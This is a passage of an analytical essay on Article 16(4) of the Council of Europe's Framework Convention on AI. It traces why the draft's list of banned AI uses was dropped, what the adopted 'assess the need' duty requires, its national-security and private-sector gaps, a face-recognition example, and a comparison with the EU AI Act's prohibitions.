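The public documents don't show who proposed "assess the need". The Council of Europe's *9th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2024) mentions only proposals on various aspects of risk management in Article 16. It also says that an informal session of the Drafting Group on 17 and 18 January 2024 produced wording suggestions, and that another was planned for 8 February. At that plenary, Schneider asked delegations not to bring up new proposals. By March the working draft was in its third revision, which the Council of Europe's *10th Meeting, Agenda* (2024) marks as confidential. A government could ask for the weaker verb without defending it in public, so closed drafting may have mattered here, though it couldn't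 have in January 2023.

The CAI approved the treaty on 14 March 2024. The Council of Europe's *10th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2024) does not mention the ban clause, but it notes that the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions criticised both the text and the way the committee had examined it. That same week, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, was concerned that the draft might not provide a strong and effective legal framework, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published EDPS Statement regarding Plenary Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI* reports that the Parliamentary Assembly, made up of national parliamentarians, backed the draft on 18 April by 66 votes to none. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May.

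### Why the list went

Schneider dropped the list in January 2023, and nobody put it back in the following fourteen months. There is better evidence for why nobody restored it than for why Schneider dropped it.

Schneider explained the revised draft only in general terms, telling the January plenary that it drew on CAHAI's work and reflected comments that delegations and observers had made before and during the September meeting. In those comments, Japan had doubted that any paragraph of Article 14 was feasible, while ALLAI had wanted wider bans. The meeting report doesn't link the deletion to any of these comments, and nothing in the public documents justifies blaming a particular state.

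His account makes the EU an unlikely cause. The EU had no mandate until November, so it had taken no position on the draft in September. The mandate stressed consistency with EU law. A Council of the EU paper had set out an option under which the treaty would be "fully consistent" with the proposed AI Act, the EU's AI law, though that option concerned national security. The EU could have pressed Schneider privately between November and January. But the proposed AI Act also had a list of prohibited practices. That list was narrower than Article 14 in places, since it banned social scoring only by public authorities and did not ban emotion recognition, so a wish for consistency would have been a reason to trim Article 14 rather than delete it.

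The EU's delay probably mattered more for what came later. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study based partly on interviews, found that Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until they had their mandate. Many EU governments, including Germany, France and Spain, then put broad participation ahead of an ambitious text. They could do so because the AI Act would bind them whatever the treaty contained. This largely explains why governments that accepted bans at home did not push for them in Strasbourg.

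Broad participation meant, above all, the United States. In November 2022 Jan Kleijssen, the Council of Europe director responsible for the project, told the Bureau about a visit to Washington, where senior officials had shown "great interest" in the committee's work. According to Hoxtell, American negotiators favoured high-level principles and wanted to regulate only public uses of AI, partly because Congress had not settled its own approach. The first preference counts against any list of bans. But two of the three bans in Article 14 bound only public authorities, so they would have fitted the narrower scope the Americans wanted. American officials also hoped the treaty would establish what democratic states should and should not do with AI, which is close to the purpose of a red line. The American campaign for which there is good evidence concerned private companies, as Euractiv's *EU’s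 AI ambitions at risk* (2023) reports.

The ministers' instruction of June 2022 to focus on "general common principles" is a slightly better supported explanation for the change in January. At the same Bureau meeting, two months before the revised draft, Kleijssen reminded members that the ministers' decisions bound them on the treaty's content as well as its deadline. But the abridged report doesn't connect his reminder with the bans, and Schneider had by then known for months what the ministers wanted.

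Doubts about technology-specific rules also appear in the written comments from Switzerland and Malta. The revised draft is consistent with these doubts, since its general duties concern effects on people and rarely mention a technique. Such doubts could explain why the biometric ban was dropped, but they less easily explain why the social scoring ban was, since that ban already dealt largely with an effect.

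A preamble paragraph in the revised draft may also help explain why the list disappeared. According to that paragraph, the treaty's "framework character" means that later instruments, binding or not, may supplement it for specific sectors. On that view, a ban on emotion recognition by the police belongs in a later protocol. The argument is reasonable, but the draft did not oblige anyone to write such a protocol.

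Hoxtell reports that three civil society groups, AlgorithmWatch, Access Now and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, pressed for the treaty to explicitly ban unacceptable uses. Access Now's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023), issued three weeks after the revised draft, was less clear. It asked the CAI to take CAHAI's final paper as its baseline. That would have brought back the category of unacceptable risk, but not the list, which CAHAI had never recommended.

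A preference for national discretion is the explanation that best fits the wording. The January clause left the decision to a "competent domestic authority", and in September 2022 the secretariat had described red lines as a sensitive matter on which states needed leeway. But it said this while presenting the draft that still contained the list, so this preference alone can't explain why Schneider changed the text by January.

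## What Article 16(4) requires and what has come of it

Article 16(4) is one sentence long and leaves nearly every decision to the individual state. Each party "shall assess the need for" a ban, a moratorium or "other appropriate measures" for uses of AI that the party itself considers incompatible with human rights, a functioning democracy or the rule of law.

### The wording

The duty falls on "each Party", meaning a state that has joined the treaty, or the EU. It does not apply directly to companies. The January 2023 draft mentioned a "competent domestic authority", but the adopted clause leaves open whether a parliament, a ministry or a regulator should carry out the duty.

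The word "shall" makes Article 16(4) binding, but it only requires a state to make an assessment. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Lund University legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova calls this a procedural obligation and finds no duty to ban anything (she cites the clause as 16(3)). The clause sets no deadline, prescribes no form and doesn't require publication, so an internal memorandum could be enough.

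A state has to assess whether it needs a ban, not just whether the use does harm. It could decide that a use is incompatible with human rights but that strict licensing would solve the problem, because the clause also allows "other appropriate measures". Read alone, the clause would even let a state conclude that it needs no measure at all. But Article 4 requires each party to have measures ensuring that AI activities are consistent with its human rights obligations, so a government that has judged a use incompatible with human rights can hardly let it continue unchanged.

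A state must make the assessment only if it "considers" a use incompatible, so a government that likes a system has a good reason not to reach that conclusion. Two other rules make the conclusion harder to avoid. Article 16(1) requires parties to identify and assess the risks of AI systems, so the government should have the evidence, and international law requires states to perform treaties in good faith. But the treaty creates no court that could overrule a party's judgement, and Article 29 leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means the parties choose.

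### The drafters' commentary

The Council of Europe (2024) published an explanatory report with the treaty. On Article 16(4), the drafters named no use that a party ought to consider incompatible. They confirmed that each party decides both whether a use is incompatible and whether the answer is a ban or something milder. They then added some advice, most of it familiar from CAHAI's work of 2021:

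- States should consider a moratorium or ban only where they find that a use poses an "unacceptable risk".
- They may also examine carefully whether other measures could mitigate the risk.
- Any measure should come with a review procedure, so that the state can update or reverse it.
- Public consultation is important when states discuss such measures.

The review can also lead to more bans. The drafters cited the discovery of "new unacceptable practices" as a reason to update the measures, whereas CAHAI had described review only as a way to end a ban.

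This advice makes a ban look harder to justify than the treaty does, because the clause itself doesn't mention unacceptable risk. But the advice isn't binding, since the explanatory report is described in its opening as not being an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. Article 22 lets any party give people more protection than the treaty requires, so a state could ban a use without following the advice, although a company fighting the ban would quote it. The report also mistakenly joins the three grounds with "and" where the treaty has "or", but the treaty's wording prevails.

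The record of the treaty's negotiation, which lawyers can normally consult when a treaty is unclear, is of little help here. In April 2025 the CAI's secretariat told Stoyanova that the preparatory works, including the positions of different states, were not open to the public.

### Which uses the clause reaches

Under Article 3(1)(a), a party must apply the whole treaty to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, Article 3(1)(b) requires a party only to "address risks and impacts" in keeping with the treaty's purpose. The party can do this by applying the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to those actors or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare which it will do, and can change its declaration at any time.

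Article 16(4) is in Chapter V, so a state that picks the second option does not have to assess whether to ban, for example, social scoring by private landlords. It must still address the risk, but the drafters accepted that it could do so through "administrative and voluntary measures". The Parliamentary Assembly had taken a stricter view in its own resolutions, though it later backed the draft unanimously. According to *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), a page kept by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group, the Assembly considered voluntary self-regulation by companies inadequate.

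Norway has chosen the first option, as Stoyanova notes. The EU planned to do the same.

National security is the largest gap. Under Article 3(2), a party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out, on the understanding that they comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. In September 2023 civil society groups had asked governments to leave national security out of the text, or to mention it only as a ground for restricting rights by law, where necessary and proportionate. They partly got the second option. The drafters wrote in the commentary, rather than the treaty, that security activities which interfere with human rights need a legal basis and must be necessary and proportionate where human rights treaties require it.

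Article 3(4) excludes national defence altogether, in line with the Council of Europe's founding statute. Research on systems not yet available for use is also outside the treaty, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Parties must report to the Conference of the Parties, a body of their representatives, within two years of joining and periodically after that. Each report must describe how the party applies the treaty to public and private actors. Nothing expressly requires the reports to include an Article 16(4) assessment, but the Conference decides on the format and could ask for one. It could also recommend how parties should understand "incompatible". Its recommendations would not be legally binding, though the drafters expected parties to take them into account in good faith.

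### Live face recognition in a public square

Suppose a state's police want to scan faces in public squares and compare them with a watchlist as people walk past. The police are a public authority, and the drafters confirmed that the treaty covers ordinary law enforcement, so the state must first carry out the risk assessment in Article 16(1) and (2). It must weigh the severity and likelihood of harm, document the risks and keep monitoring them. Where appropriate, it must also test the system before first use and consider the views of the people whose rights are at stake.

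If the government concludes that scanning is compatible with human rights, given a clear legal basis and a short watchlist, Article 16(4) requires nothing more. If it concludes that scanning everyone at a political demonstration is incompatible with freedom of assembly, it must assess whether to ban, suspend or restrict that use. It may well choose only to restrict it, for instance by requiring a judge's approval.

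For a member state of the Council of Europe, the case law of the European Court of Human Rights bears on that judgement. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), which Stoyanova lists among the closest precedents, police used face recognition to identify a man who had staged a peaceful solo protest in the Moscow metro, and then to find and arrest him. The court found violations of his rights to privacy and free expression. It didn't rule out police face recognition in general, but it called for detailed rules and strong safeguards, above all for live systems. After that ruling, a government could hardly maintain in good faith that using live face recognition to find peaceful protesters is compatible with human rights.

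If an intelligence service runs the same cameras to follow suspected foreign agents, Article 3(2) applies, and the state has no obligation to carry out an assessment under Article 16(4) or to do anything else under the treaty. Human rights law still binds it. The exemption depends on the purpose and not on the agency, so if the service starts looking for pickpockets, the treaty applies to that part of its work. The treaty's weak point here is that it has no procedure for checking a government's claim that national security is at stake, and a government could describe many terrorism inquiries as either national security or ordinary policing.

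| Who runs the cameras, and why | Can Article 16(4) apply? |
|---|---|
| The police, to find crime suspects | Yes, once the state considers the use incompatible |
| A security firm working for the police | Yes, on the same condition |
| A shopping centre, to spot shoplifters | Only if the state has chosen to apply the treaty's obligations to private actors |
| An intelligence service, to protect national security | No |
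| The armed forces, for national defence | No |

### Is the clause too weak?

According to CAIDP's summary, the European Data Protection Supervisor's concerns about the draft in March 2024 included a "lack of clear prohibitions". The criticism came partly from inside the talks, because the EU's delegation included people from the Supervisor's office.

CAIDP's founder, Marc Rotenberg, who took part in both CAHAI and the CAI, is much more positive. Rotenberg (2025) writes in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* that the treaty "recognizes the need to prohibit certain AI systems". That overstates the clause, which obliges parties to consider whether there is such a need but allows them to decide every time that there isn't.

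A better defence is that the worst uses are already illegal. The drafters wrote that the treaty was not meant to create new human rights, only to help states apply their existing obligations to AI. The US State Department, which Rotenberg quotes, praised the treaty as "a powerful affirmation of the relevance of existing human rights obligations". On this view, a list of bans would add little, because mass surveillance of political opponents violates human rights whether or not a treaty on AI mentions it.

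Existing law is vague about AI, which was one reason for having a treaty. CAHAI's 2020 study had identified a "legal gap": human rights are worded so broadly that people can't easily tell what they require of an AI system. Stoyanova argues that Article 4 doesn't close the gap, since it refers back to the same rights. When she wrote, the European Court of Human Rights had not yet decided a case about harm from AI systems as such. Courts are also slow. Moscow police arrested Glukhin in 2019, and he won his case four years later. Under a ban, the police would have known beforehand what they could not do. The court also has no jurisdiction over the United States, Canada or Japan, so for those countries "existing human rights law" means a different and often smaller set of obligations.

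Defenders also argue that a treaty with bans would have attracted fewer parties. CAHAI had made a similar argument for a framework convention, which it expected states to be more willing to join. This is plausible, particularly for non-European governments, five of which have signed: the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. But ratification matters more than signature, and two years after its adoption the treaty had made little progress towards it, though nobody can say whether a stricter treaty would have done better or worse.

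Stoyanova takes a position between the two camps. She finds that the negotiators lowered the level of protection, but denies that abstract obligations are necessarily weaker than detailed ones. She compares the treaty with the EU's AI Act, which puts its main safeguards on "high-risk" systems but allows exceptions to that category. A system that helps officials examine asylum claims, for example, can be excepted if it poses no "significant risk of harm", perhaps because it performs only a "narrow procedural task". The treaty has no such categories and so no such exceptions. This is a fair defence of leaving out risk levels, but it doesn't justify leaving out bans, and Stoyanova doesn't claim that it does. She expressly sets aside the practices that the AI Act prohibits, and notes that the Act allows no general derogation from those prohibitions.

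### Signatures, ratification and the AI Act's bans

The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and ten states and the EU signed that day. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. Bosnia and Herzegovina became the 18th signatory in December, according to CADE's *Bosnia and Herzegovina signs Council of Europe’s AI Framework Convention* (2025), and the Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 when Albania signed on 15 June 2026. (Rotenberg's figure of 37 for January 2025 is higher because he counts all 27 EU countries separately.)

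The treaty enters into force just over three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, already includes Albania's signature but gives no date on which the treaty takes effect for the EU, so the fifth ratification had probably not arrived by mid-June. The fifth ratification would have had to arrive by the end of August for the treaty to be in force by December 2026.

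The treaty has no parties until it enters into force, so no government has to make an assessment under Article 16(4) before then. If the fifth ratification came after mid-June, the first reports can't be due before October 2028.

The EU has in effect done its assessment already. In the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion* (2025), the Commission planned for the EU to join alone, without its member states, and to carry out the treaty exclusively through the AI Act and other EU law. A draft declaration committed the EU to applying the treaty's obligations to private actors as well. The Commission pointed to the AI Act's "relevant prohibitions", which are in Article 5. As adopted in 2024, that article bans:

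- manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways that cause such harm
- social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras
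- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometrics to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation
- live remote biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions

The AI Act's last ban covers the cameras in the square. Police in an EU country may use them only to search for certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They also need a national law that allows it and, except in urgent cases, prior approval from a court or an independent authority. Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to assess every year whether the list of bans needs amending, a duty very close to the one in Article 16(4). But the Act, like the treaty, excludes national security, so neither covers an intelligence service's cameras.

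Countries outside the EU get no such list by joining the treaty. Armenia or the United Kingdom would take on the duty to assess on top of their own laws and the European Convention on Human Rights, while Canada or Japan would take it on top of their own laws and the global human rights treaties they have accepted. Their own legislatures would have to pass any bans.
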